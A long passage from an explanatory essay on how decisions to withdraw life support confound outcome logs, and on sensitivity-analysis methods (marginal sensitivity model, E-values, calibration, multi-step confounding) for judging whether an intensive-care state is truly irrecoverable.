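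Decisions to withdraw support also depend on more than prognosis. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* (Abboud, Jutras and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 studies of patients with severe brain injuries. Older patients were consistently more likely to have support withdrawn, and in one study age predicted early withdrawal better than the severity of the injury did. Most of the studies that examined race found that withdrawal was more common among White patients. Age is one of the 44 variables in Fatemi and colleagues' data. If doctors also withdraw support sooner from older patients with sepsis, the networks will overestimate how hopeless those patients' states are. Age itself reduces the chance of surviving sepsis, and the log cannot separate the two effects.

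### When stopping is right

A decision to withdraw support can be right even if recovery was possible. Elmer and colleagues count any patient who leaves hospital conscious as having a good outcome, including those who depend on others for daily care. Some people would not want to survive in that condition, or to go through weeks of intensive care for a 2% chance of it. Elmer and colleagues accept that families can properly choose withdrawal in such cases, and they do not judge individual decisions. The best recovery probability measures what is achievable, but a family also has to consider what the patient would have wanted.

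Many of the forecasts are probably also correct. The experts' low median estimate suggests this, as does some evidence from patients whose support continued despite poor test results. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings* reports no unexpected late recoveries among such patients at one hospital. In Mertens and colleagues' terms, most withdrawals may be operative. They argue that this does not fix the data, because nobody can tell which deaths are operative. Even a doctor who is always right gets no evidence of it from patients who die after withdrawal.

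Waiting longer would help with some of this, but Graham explains that a patient with a severe brain injury is often physically unstable for only a short time, during which withdrawing a ventilator usually leads to a quick death. Later the patient may be able to survive without it, in a state that he or she would have found unacceptable. Families who fear this outcome have a reason to decide early, before the prognosis is clear. Graham proposes that doctors treat aggressively at first and then presume in favour of withdrawing treatment, including artificial nutrition, once it is clear that the patient will not recover to an acceptable level.

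Some researchers already require doctors to wait before withdrawing support. Under the protocol for TEMP-CARE, a trial of fever control after cardiac arrest described in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, doctors may not withdraw support solely because they expect a poor outcome until after a formal assessment, which covers patients still in intensive care and not awake 72 hours after joining the trial. The delay gives patients who recover quickly time to wake. In Elmer and colleagues' registry, half of those who recovered had woken within 47 hours. But if doctors withdraw support after the assessment because they expect a poor outcome, their forecast is still self-confirming.

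Doctors could check a forecast of a poor outcome only by continuing to treat patients whom they believe the treatment is harming. Mertens and colleagues consider this hard to justify and arguably a harm in itself. Recording how each patient died is much easier. Elmer and colleagues could separate 867 withdrawals from 246 brain deaths because the registry's staff had noted the circumstances at the time. If staff record only that patients died, an analyst cannot tell which deaths followed from a forecast.

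## Sensitivity analysis for one decision

Better records can prevent some of these errors in future, but they can't repair an old log. Suppose 1,500 patients were in the same state, doctors gave 300 of them (20%) a certain drug, and all 1,500 died. If there were no hidden confounders, the rule of three would put the drug's success rate at 1% at most. With no assumption about hidden confounders, the rate could be as high as about 80%, because the drug might have saved everyone who didn't get it. *Sensitivity analysis* covers the range between these two limits. The analyst calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion, then judges whether one that strong is plausible.

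### Limits on the odds of treatment

Two widely used models limit how far hidden information could have shifted the odds of treatment. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. Let $e(s)$ be the share of patients in state $s$ who received the treatment, which can be calculated from the log, and let $e(s,u)$ be the chance that a patient in that state with hidden characteristics $u$ received it.

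The statistician Paul Rosenbaum's model compares two patients with the same recorded state and different hidden characteristics:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\text{odds of } e(s,u)}{\text{odds of } e(s,u')} \le \Gamma$$

If Γ is 1, treatment was as good as random among patients with the same record. If Γ is 2, hidden information could at most double one such patient's odds of treatment relative to another's.

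The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares each patient with the average for the state:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\text{odds of } e(s,u)}{\text{odds of } e(s)} \le \Lambda$$

In the example, the average odds of getting the drug are 0.25. With Λ = 5, each patient's odds were between 0.05 and 1.25, so their chance of getting it was between 4.8% and 56%. In terms a clinician can understand, however strong or weak a patient looked at the bedside, doctors would have given the drug to at least one in 21 patients like that and at most five in nine.

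Dorn and Guo (2021) point out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* that the analyst does not have to say how many hidden factors there are or how they influenced the choice. The model also sets no limit on how strongly these factors affect recovery.

Λ and Γ measure confounding on different scales. With Λ = 5, one patient's odds can be 25 times another's (1.25 against 0.05). *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) shows that the marginal model therefore corresponds to Rosenbaum's with Γ = Λ². An analyst who takes a plausible Γ from one study and uses it as Λ in another allows for more confounding than intended.

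### A true zero stays at zero

The marginal model has an odd consequence for claims that a state is irrecoverable. This consequence is derived from the definition of Λ, not from data.

Let $r$ be the recovery rate among patients who received action $a$, and $q$ the rate that the other patients would have had with it. If $u$ includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, the action works equally well for treated and untreated patients with the same $u$. The rates $r$ and $q$ can then differ only because some hidden groups are more common among the untreated. Bayes' rule shows how much more common:

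$$\frac{P(u \mid s, \text{not } a)}{P(u \mid s, a)} = \frac{\text{odds of } e(s)}{\text{odds of } e(s,u)} \le \Lambda$$

Multiplying each group's share by its recovery rate under $a$ and adding up the groups gives

$$\frac{r}{\Lambda} \le q \le \Lambda r$$

So Λ also limits the ratio between the two recovery rates. If $r$ is exactly zero, $q$ is also zero for any finite Λ. An analyst could conclude that no hidden confounder of finite strength would change the verdict.

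*Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) explains that the marginal model treats unobserved outcomes as a reweighted version of the outcomes in the log. If every recorded outcome is a death, any reweighting contains only deaths, so the model can't account for the possibility that someone could have survived. The paper warns that the model may not be useful when the two sets of outcomes are very different, and proposes another model for such cases.

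A dead-end claim is most likely to be wrong when a hidden group of patients never received a treatment that could have saved them. In the earlier surgery example, doctors never operated on the robust patients, though surgery would have saved half of them. Their odds of surgery were zero, which no finite Λ allows in a state where other patients had the operation. Choosing any finite Λ therefore means assuming that every hidden kind of patient sometimes had surgery, which rules out this case.

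The table shows what happens as doctors approach that extreme. In each row, they operate on a small share of the robust patients and don't operate on the same share of the frail ones. Surgery for everyone would save 25% of patients in every row.

| Robust patients who have surgery | Λ | Recorded success rate of surgery | Success rate if the others had surgery | Chance of no recoveries in 500 operations |
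|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5% | 45% | Almost none |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% | 49.5% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% | 49.95% | 78% |
| None | Infinite | 0% | 50% | 100% |

In the first three rows, Λ times the recorded rate equals the success rate that the other patients would have had. As doctors become stricter, Λ grows while the recorded rate shrinks, and the product stays close to 50%. In the last row, the product is infinity times zero, which could be anything. In the third row, the true rate is above zero, but a log of 500 operations would probably contain no recoveries. An analyst who concluded that the rate was zero would miss a treatment that could save a quarter of the patients.

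### Three hundred deaths on one drug

With a real log, the analyst should therefore start from the upper confidence limit on $r$. For the 300 patients who received the drug, that limit is 1%. If everyone had received it, the success rate would be at most

$$r\,e(s) + \Lambda r\,\bigl(1 - e(s)\bigr) = 0.01 \times 0.2 + 5 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 = 4.2\%$$

| Λ | Upper limit on the drug's success rate |
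|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 4.2% |
| 10 | 8.2% |
| 50 | 40.2% |
| No assumption | 80.2% |

A verdict based on a 1% threshold fails as soon as Λ exceeds 1, while one based on 5% holds until Λ reaches 6. To get the limit below 1% with Λ = 5, the analyst would need about 1,260 deaths on the drug and no recoveries.

More records can also create false confidence. After 30,000 such deaths, the limit with Λ = 5 would be 0.04%, while the limit with no assumption would still be about 80%. The 0.04% figure depends entirely on the choice of Λ, and the log fits every value of Λ equally well.

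To bound the best recovery probability, the analyst must also consider the other 1,200 patients, all of whom died. If Λ = 5 applies to their treatment too, no rule for choosing between the two treatments could save more than 4.2% of patients, even one that used the hidden information. The drug determines this limit because the log contains much less data on it than on the other treatment.

*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) extends bounds of this kind to any number of distinct treatments. The paper uses the bounds to find the policy with the best guaranteed result, but the same model also gives the upper limit, which is needed to judge a state irrecoverable. When there are many treatments, the rarest one has the most effect on that judgment. If only 21 of the 1,500 patients had received one of the doses, the upper limit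 for that dose would be 13% without hidden confounding and about 66% with Λ = 5.

### Sharper bounds

The 4.2% is a *sharp* bound, meaning the lowest upper limit that the data and the assumption allow. An older method, which Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya published in 2019, would give 10.5% for the same log. An analyst who used the older method with a threshold of 5% or 10% would therefore reach the opposite verdict.

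Dorn and Guo found the reason for the difference. In these methods, each treated patient stands for a number of patients in the state. With Λ = 5 and 20% treated, that number can range from 1.8 to 21. Suppose three of the 300 treated patients had recovered, which is the 1% limit. To get the highest possible success rate, the older method counts each recovery as 21 patients and each death as 1.8. The 300 treated patients then stand for about 600 people, although the state contained 1,500. If they must stand for all 1,500, the three recoveries still count as 63 patients, which is only 4.2% of the total.

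Adding an instrument, the kind of outside variable that narrowed the bounds for right heart catheterization, can lower the limit further. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines an instrument with Λ. It applies the method to an Oregon experiment in which a lottery decided who could apply for Medicaid, and shows that using both assumptions can strengthen conclusions about how coverage affects emergency-department use.

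Suppose patients end up at one of two hospitals purely by chance. One hospital gives the drug to 20% of its patients and the other to 90%, and each has recorded 300 deaths on the drug and no recoveries. With Λ = 5, the second hospital's log puts an upper limit of 1.4% on the chance of recovery with the drug. Since the two hospitals' patients are alike, this limit also applies at the first hospital, whose own log gives 4.2%. With no bound on Λ, the second hospital's log still gives a limit of 10.9%. Using the hospital as an instrument therefore helps even if doctors never gave the drug to some hidden group, in which case no finite Λ holds.

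Sensitivity models can't help with a dose nobody received. Zhang notes that existing models for continuous doses all define hidden confounding relative to how often doctors gave the dose, which requires that frequency to be above zero. Zhang's smoothness assumption can still give an answer. Suppose every patient received 3 units of a drug and died, and one more unit can change any patient's chance of recovery by at most two percentage points. Then 5 units could save at most 4% of them, however strongly hidden factors influenced the doctors. But a drug that does nothing below 4 units and works well above that would break the assumption, and nobody could detect this from the log because it has no data on doses above 3 units.

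### The E-value

Another approach limits how strongly the confounder is linked to both treatment and outcome. It goes back to 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered whether some unrecorded trait, rather than smoking, might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. In one large study, regular smokers died of lung cancer about 11 times as often as other men. They argued that a trait that fully explained this would have to be at least 11 times as common among the smokers.

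Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, generalised the argument to any number and kind of hidden confounders. Let $RR_{EU}$ be the largest ratio between the shares of a hidden group among treated and untreated patients, and $RR_{UD}$ the largest ratio between the risks of the outcome in two hidden groups with the same treatment. Confounding can change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

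$$B = \frac{RR_{EU} \times RR_{UD}}{RR_{EU} + RR_{UD} - 1}$$

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, then reduced this to one number. The *E-value* is the smallest strength that both links must have, if they are equally strong, to explain away an observed risk ratio $RR$ above 1:

$$\text{E-value} = RR + \sqrt{RR \times (RR - 1)}$$

If the ratio is below 1, the analyst first inverts it. In one of their examples, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The study had not adjusted for the mothers' smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, $B$ would be 1.6 and the true ratio at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.3, so a confounder would need risk ratios of about 7 with both feeding and death to explain the whole association.

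The E-value works well for testing evidence that a treatment has an effect. It suits claims of irrecoverability poorly, because those are claims about an absolute chance of recovery and claims that treatments have *no* effect. Suppose none of 500 patients recovered after surgery, 50 of 500 recovered with standard care, and the rest died. The risk ratio for recovery is zero, so its inverse and the E-value are infinite, and the harm from surgery looks impossible to explain away by confounding. If the analyst counts deaths instead, the risk ratio is 1/0.9 and the E-value is 1.46, so the same harm looks very easy to explain away.

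If nobody recovered with either treatment, the ratio for recovery is zero divided by zero. The ratio for death is 1, which gives the lowest possible E-value, 1. VanderWeele and Ding warn that a low E-value means only that the evidence of an effect is weak and cannot establish that there is none. They also describe a version for moving the ratio to another value. Moving it to 0.99, which would mean that surgery saves one patient in 100, requires links of at least 1.11. But that figure is the same for every state without recoveries, regardless of how many deaths the log contains or how doctors chose the treatment.

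*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes a different bound, by Arvid Sjölander, that needs no guesses about the confounder. It uses the observed risks and the share of patients treated. For the 1,500 deaths, it puts the true death ratio between 0.2 and 1.25. The lower end means the drug would have saved 80% of patients, which matches the no-assumption bounds.

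Even where an E-value makes sense, it is hard to interpret. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study the link between anti-inflammatory drugs and later psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 14 recorded variables as the complete set of confounders. Leaving out all 14 raised the risk ratio only from 1.15 to 1.24, a bias of 7%. But under Ding and VanderWeele's definitions, the strengths of the omitted confounders were 9.93 and 261, far above the E-value of 1.79. Both strengths are maxima over every combination of the 14 variables, so a few unusual groups of patients can make them very large. Λ is also a maximum over hidden groups and has the same weakness.

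### Choosing Λ from measured variables

Analysts cannot determine the true Λ from the log, so they often compare candidate values with the influence of variables they did measure, which is called *calibration* or *benchmarking*. They treat one measured variable as if it were hidden and calculate how much it changes the odds of treatment.

Suppose a third of the patients have high lactate, a sign of poor circulation, and doctors give the drug to 40% of them and 10% of the others, or 20% of patients overall. Learning that a patient has high lactate then raises the odds of treatment from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.7. If frailty, which the log omits, influenced doctors about as much as lactate did, Λ = 2.7 is reasonable. With that value, the drug's upper limit is 2.3%.

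McClean, Branson and Kennedy (2024), in *Calibrated sensitivity models*, build the comparison into the model. Instead of limiting hidden confounding to a fixed number, they limit it to a multiple $k$ of the measured confounding $M$:

$$\text{hidden confounding} \le k\,M$$

The analyst can then say, for example, that the verdict holds unless frailty mattered more than twice as much as lactate. In this version of Rosenbaum's model, both sides are logarithms of odds ratios, so doubling the confounding squares the factor. Squaring Λ raises it from 2.7 to 7.1 and raises the limit to 5.9%. The method also accounts for the uncertainty in estimating $M$, which most analysts ignore and which can make a conclusion more or less robust than it seemed.

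The choice of comparison matters a great deal. If the log also contains blood acidity, which carries much of the same information as lactate, leaving out either one alone changes little, so both look unimportant. McClean and colleagues discuss leaving out groups of similar variables to avoid this. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025), which deals with the time until an event such as death, also averages the results over groups of a chosen size. McClean and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can abuse the freedom to choose by picking weak variables for comparison and then reporting that only a confounder many times stronger could change the result.

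A deeper objection is that the strength of the measured variables implies nothing about the hidden one unless they are alike in the relevant way. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) calls this similarity a strong assumption, but still considers benchmarks useful for applying what researchers know about familiar confounders. For the marginal model, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), the assumption is that omitting the hidden confounder causes the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the measured one. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives an example in which informal benchmarking underestimates the bias even though the researcher is right about how the hidden confounder compares with a measured one.

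Calibration also tends to leave out the comparisons most relevant to claims of irrecoverability. McClean and colleagues have to assume that measured confounding is finite, since otherwise their bounds would be infinitely wide. It is infinite if some recorded fact, such as an allergy, always ruled the drug out. Analysts normally exclude such patients beforehand, because the log has no data on how the drug would work for them, and then calibrate Λ on the remaining variables. But recorded facts often rule treatments out, or nearly so. In ICU-Sepsis, for example, most dose combinations are unsupported in a typical state. Since recorded facts rule out treatments so often, facts that doctors saw but did not record may sometimes have done so too.

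Before choosing a value for Λ, an analyst could therefore ask the clinicians whether they would always have withheld the drug from some kind of patient in that state. If so, and the log doesn't identify those patients, every finite Λ is too small.

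## Sensitivity analysis over many decisions, and how practitioners use it

In the sepsis data, doctors choose doses up to 18 times for one patient. Frailty that they can see but the log omits may influence every choice, so an error that is small for one decision can multiply over a hospital stay.

### How a factor of 1.5 becomes 1,478

Suppose half of the patients in a state are robust and half are frail. Robust patients recover and frail patients die, whatever doctors do. At each decision, doctors give an ineffective drug to two thirds of the frail patients and one third of the robust ones, so half of all patients get it and Λ is 2. Namkoong and colleagues use a similar example to show how confounding builds up.

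To estimate what would happen if everyone always got the drug, an analyst reweights the patients who always got it. Each decision doubles a patient's weight, because half of the patients in the state got the drug. But a robust patient had only a one-in-three chance of getting it, so each decision should triple that patient's weight. The robust patient's weight is therefore too small by a factor of 1.5 after one decision and by $1.5^{18}$, or about 1,478, after eighteen.

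| Decisions | Missing factor | Estimated recovery rate if everyone always gets the drug | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 9.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.9% | 50% |
| 18 | 1,478 | 0.03% | 50% |

If the analyst also used earlier doses to estimate the chance of treatment, the estimates for two or more decisions would be even lower. In a real log, the last estimate would be zero, because only about one patient in 775 million would be robust and get the drug all 18 times. This course of treatment would then look hopeless, although the state as a whole would not, since half of its patients recover.

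With Λ = 2, a sensitivity analysis must multiply the upper limit by 1.5 for every such decision. A limit of 1% rises to 5.1% after four decisions and exceeds 100% after twelve, so it no longer excludes anything. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, warn that bounds which allow the worst case separately at each step may be too conservative to be useful.

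### Confounding at one decision

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that if hidden information can affect every decision, critics can almost always question the estimate. They obtain useful bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision and that the analyst knows which one. For example, a physician might use unrecorded impressions to decide whether to give a patient antibiotics on arrival, after which the team follows a protocol based on recorded vital signs. Hidden information then contributes only one factor to the error, however long the patient stays.

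The test of the new bounds used a sepsis simulator with up to five decisions and compared policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. When the true confounding was Γ = 5 in Rosenbaum's model, the new bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder method, which multiplies or divides each trajectory's result by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75. The new bounds do better mainly because they require the reweighted patients to add up to the right total, as the sharp bounds for one decision do.

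The second test simulated speech therapy for children with autism who speak very little. After 12 weeks, clinicians decided whether to add a speech-generating device, based partly on impressions they did not record. In one version with Γ = 2, the worse of two treatment plans had the higher ordinary estimate, and the bounds correctly showed that confounding could explain this. In a version without confounding, the bounds showed that the better plan was superior for any assumed Γ up to 2.78, while the cruder method could show this only up to 1.32.

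Namkoong and colleagues built their simulations so that confounding affected only one decision. This assumption would be hard to defend for a claim that a patient is past recovery, because doctors in intensive care reassess patients every few hours, and the same impression of frailty can influence each decision to give more treatment or hold back. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few trajectories matched the policies they wanted to evaluate.

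### Hidden factors that pass and hidden factors that last

Another way to limit the damage is to assume that hidden factors do not last. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) assumes, like the causal Bellman equation, that they take a new, independent value at each step. Its example is a central bank responding to oil shocks, which might reasonably be unrelated from one quarter to the next. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, by Bruns-Smith and Zhou, uses a weaker condition. A confounder is *memoryless* if its current value is independent of the past once the recorded state is known. A brief episode of distress that a nurse notices but does not write down might qualify. Frailty qualifies only if the recorded state includes good enough proxies for it, such as age, other illnesses and regular assessments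 of what the patient can do.

With memoryless confounding, the recorded state still contains everything needed to predict the effects of a policy that uses only recorded information, so the recursion for the best recovery probability still works for such policies, with a separate allowance for confounding at each step. Suppose patients stay in one recorded state unless they recover, and a treatment has a recorded 0.1% chance of recovery per decision. Hidden information can again change the weights by a factor of up to 1.5 at each decision.

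| Hidden factor | Upper limit on recovery over 18 decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Redrawn at each decision | 2.7% |
| Lasts for the whole stay | No useful limit |

If the unobserved factor is redrawn at each decision, the chance per decision rises to at most 0.15%. If it persists across decisions, doctors may have repeatedly passed over the patients who could recover, so hardly any of them appear among the patients who were always treated.

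Bruns-Smith compared the two kinds of bound on four standard test problems, with confounding only at the first decision. In one problem, the new policy scored −15.7 without confounding, and the recorded policy scored −18.2. The lower bound that assumes redrawn factors was −16.0, so the new policy was still clearly better. Namkoong and colleagues' method, which allows factors to last, gave a lower bound of −64.5. The two methods define the strength of confounding differently, but when Bruns-Smith set it to the same value in both, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds were still unusable in two of the four problems.

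Even memoryless confounding distorts estimates more over longer periods. In a simple linear model, Bruns-Smith and Zhou find that the possible error grows at most in proportion to the number of decisions if disturbances die out, but can grow exponentially if they compound. A patient whose failing organs damage one another may be closer to the exponential case.

These papers disagree about which hidden factors their assumption covers. Kallus and Zhou write that their version also covers fixed traits such as socioeconomic status. The later paper Zhou co-wrote gives socioeconomic status as an example of a trait that probably violates it, and Bruns-Smith considers the assumption unreasonable for most medical uses. The later view seems right for frailty, which affects both treatment and recovery throughout a stay. Kallus and Zhou's method is also unsuitable for dead-ends because it estimates a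 long-run average in a system that settles into the same pattern wherever it starts. A system with two permanent endings, recovery and death, does not do that.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou propose testing whether confounding is memoryless by checking whether earlier states and treatments improve predictions of the next state. If they do, the recorded state is missing a variable that persists from one step to the next. Adding the earlier history to the state may fix this, but each addition leaves fewer comparable patients. Bruns-Smith and Zhou acknowledge that a negative result does not prove that confounding is memoryless. The test is especially weak for suspected dead-ends. If every recorded patient in a state dies, whatever the treatment, history cannot improve the prediction of death, so the test would find nothing even if treatment had depended on frailty.

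An analyst who claims a patient is past recovery should therefore assume that hidden factors persist, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. The methods for memoryless confounding also evaluate only policies that use the recorded state, while the best recovery probability also covers policies that use what clinicians see at the bedside. In addition, these methods keep a recorded zero at zero for any finite Λ, as in the one-decision case. Bruns-Smith's additional limit on how strongly the hidden factor affects the next state has the same flaw, because it also limits an odds ratio.

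### Different worlds that fit one log

*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace et al., 2024) directly measures the uncertainty due to confounding. This *delphic* uncertainty exists because different hidden factors could have produced the same log. The paper separates it from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is due to chance in what happens to a patient, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which is due to having few records.

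The log in the earlier surgery example is consistent with surgery saving nobody and with it saving 25% of patients. More records of the same kind would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but would not narrow this gap. To estimate the gap, Pace and colleagues train a collection of models with different hidden factors, all of which fit the log, and measure how much the models' estimates of an action's value differ. Their learning program then avoids actions for which the estimates differ widely.

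That is another form of pessimism. To show that a state is irrecoverable, we need to know the highest recovery rate consistent with the log, and a collection of trained models may not reveal it. If none of the models includes a group of patients whom surgery would save, they will all predict that surgery is useless.

### An E-value of 18 and no reliable benefit

A sensitivity analysis can reassure researchers when it should not, as a study of stroke treatment illustrates. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used records of 44,894 patients from 20 Korean hospitals to train programs that choose among six drug strategies after a stroke. Success depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6. When Rhee added a penalty for early deterioration, the main program appeared to outperform physicians by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point of disability corresponds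 to 0.167 in these units, so the gain was about 6% of a point. The E-value was 18.37, which would normally mean that only an extremely strong hidden confounder could explain the gain.

Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from facts known before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the actual outcome. After a similar adjustment to the penalty for early deterioration, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee's explanation is that sicker patients received different treatment and also had worse outcomes, so the programs' scores mixed severity with the effect of treatment. Rhee calls this "reward-embedded confounding". The E-value did not detect it because E-values concern unrecorded factors, and severity was recorded.

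Subtracting a number fixed before treatment should not change the true difference between two policies, because both lose the same amount. The drop in the estimated gain therefore suggests that the original evaluation had adjusted poorly for recorded severity. The estimates were also unstable. When Rhee adjusted the final outcome but not the penalty for early deterioration, the gain became a loss of 0.0065.

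To calculate the E-value, Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and treated the exponential of the result as a risk ratio of about 9.4. Rhee describes this conversion as approximate and non-standard. A more precise estimate of the same tiny gain would have produced an even higher E-value, so a reader who saw only the figure of 18.37 could easily mistake statistical precision for resistance to confounding.

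The study shows that an analysis can pass a test for hidden confounding and still fail to adjust properly for the confounders in its data. Estimated death values could have the same problem, since the sickest patients tend to get the highest doses. The study does not show that the drugs are useless or that physicians' choices were ideal. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, and physicians at these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, which left little to improve.

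### Checking the balance over 18 steps

Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, checked *covariate balance*, a routine test in epidemiology, on the MIMIC sepsis data. They trained models to predict which of the 25 dose combinations doctors would choose, and used the predictions as weights. If the weights are right, patients who received different treatments should have the same average blood pressure, lactate and other covariates after reweighting.

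In patients whom the model had not seen during training, weighting improved the balance for only the first two of up to 18 steps. When the model had to predict only the five fluid doses, weighting improved the balance for the first four. At later steps, the weighted groups were less alike than the unweighted ones. The weights varied so much that some calculations produced numbers too large for the computer to store.

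Analysts usually control such weights by capping them or by rescaling them to a fixed total. With either method, balance seemed to improve over the whole stay. Spear and colleagues show that this was misleading at later steps, where the methods are most reassuring but the data contain the least information. After enough decisions, every weight reaches the cap, so all patients count equally and the weighting has no effect. Rescaling has a similar effect because so few patients share the same long course of treatment.

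Balance alone cannot rule out hidden confounding, although Spear and colleagues also describe it as a test for this. Correct weights based on recorded measurements will balance those measurements whatever else doctors saw. In the surgery example, all 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, so the balance is perfect even though frailty determines who has the operation. Poor balance is still a good reason to distrust an estimate.

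A claim about the next 72 hours depends on a model's predictions, because past the first few decisions the log contains too few comparable patients to support reweighting. A sensitivity analysis that starts from those predictions will also contain their errors.

### What researchers report

Before these two studies, Luo and colleagues had questioned, in a 2024 critique that Rhee cites, whether the gains reported for reinforcement learning in medicine reflected real benefits of treatment. Rhee also checked three widely cited papers, including the one that introduced the "AI Clinician" for sepsis in 2018, and found that none reported an E-value. Spear and colleagues name six studies of sepsis treatment and mechanical ventilation, none of which checked covariate balance. Nine papers are too few to show how common these omissions are, but they include some of the field's best-known work.

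Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for researchers: evaluate the policy with a separately fitted model, count how many patients effectively support the estimate, calculate an E-value, check whether the outcome reflects baseline severity, repeat the analysis with a different causal method, and test whether the results hold in subgroups. Rhee's own data failed the second step because the effective sample was 0.21%, below the 10% minimum. Nobody has yet validated the checklist on other data.

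The TARGET statement, published in 2025, gives more general guidance for observational studies designed to imitate a specified randomised trial. Authors following it state the assumptions behind their causal estimates and report how sensitive the results are to those assumptions. Spear and colleagues note that none of the six studies was designed to imitate a specified trial.

Rhee's checklist is for claims that a new policy is better. A claim that a state is irrecoverable needs different entries, most importantly an upper limit on recovery and a list of the treatments it covers.

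### A report on one flagged state

Suppose 5,000 patients reached a state that an algorithm has flagged, and the analyst uses a threshold of 5%. For 4,800 of them, the log covers four further decisions and the outcome. At each decision, doctors gave a certain drug half the time, regardless of the recorded history. All 4,800 died while treatment continued. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.0625% on the recorded recovery rate.

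Another rule for giving the drug might do better. To bound how much better, the analyst multiplies 0.0625% by the largest number of patients that one recorded patient could stand for. Without hidden confounding, that number is 2 for each decision, or 16 for all four. With hidden confounding, it is $1 + \Lambda$ for each affected decision, because some patients may have had only a one in $1 + \Lambda$ chance of the treatment they received. If all four decisions were affected, the limit is

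$$0.0625\% \times (1 + \Lambda)^4$$

This limit covers every rule for giving or withholding the drug at these four decisions, including rules that use the hidden information.

| Λ | Hidden information affected only the first decision | Hidden information affected all four decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.1% |
| 2.7 | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 81% |
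| 10 | 5.5% | No limit |

The value of 2.7 comes from the earlier comparison with lactate. A complete report on the state could then look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No way of using the drug over the next four decisions gives more than a 5% chance of recovery |
| Support | About 300 patients for each of the 16 possible courses, with no recoveries |
| Untried treatments | Surgery, with no records |
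| Incomplete records | 80 transfers with unknown outcomes and 120 deaths after staff withdrew life support, or 4% of all patients |
| Upper limit without hidden confounding | 1.0% |
| Upper limit at Λ = 2.7 | 1.9% if only the first decision was affected, 11.7% if all four were |
| Upper limit with no assumption about Λ | 100% |
| Where the claim fails | At Λ = 9 if only the first decision was affected, just below Λ = 2 if all four were |
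| Assumptions that carry the claim | Unrecorded impressions influenced only the first decision, and the 200 patients with incomplete records had no better prospects than the others |

The entry on incomplete records matters as much as the choice of Λ. If all 200 of those patients could have recovered with continued treatment, 4% of the original group could have been saved without changing drugs, and the limits in the first table would no longer apply. Those limits also assume that doctors never ruled out the drug for any kind of patient.

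Clinicians can dispute the last row of the report without knowing any statistics. If they say a patient's frailty influenced all four decisions about as much as lactate did, the relevant limit is 11.7%, and the analyst has to withdraw the claim at the 5% threshold. Even if they accept both assumptions, the claim covers only the drug, and surgery might still save some of these patients.

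## Evidence from outside the log that can settle a case

The log cannot show how strong the hidden confounding was, so settling that question requires outside evidence. This can come from hospitals with different practices, chance differences between doctors, extra measurements of the hidden factor, experiments, or knowledge of what physically prevents recovery.

### Hospitals that rarely withdraw life support

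*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* (Daun, Ebert and colleagues, 2023) describes 116 patients in Mannheim whom neurologists judged to have a poor prognosis after cardiac arrest. All 116 died in hospital, 113 of them after doctors withdrew care. Nobody can use these deaths to check the neurologists' judgement, but doctors elsewhere have continued to treat similar patients.

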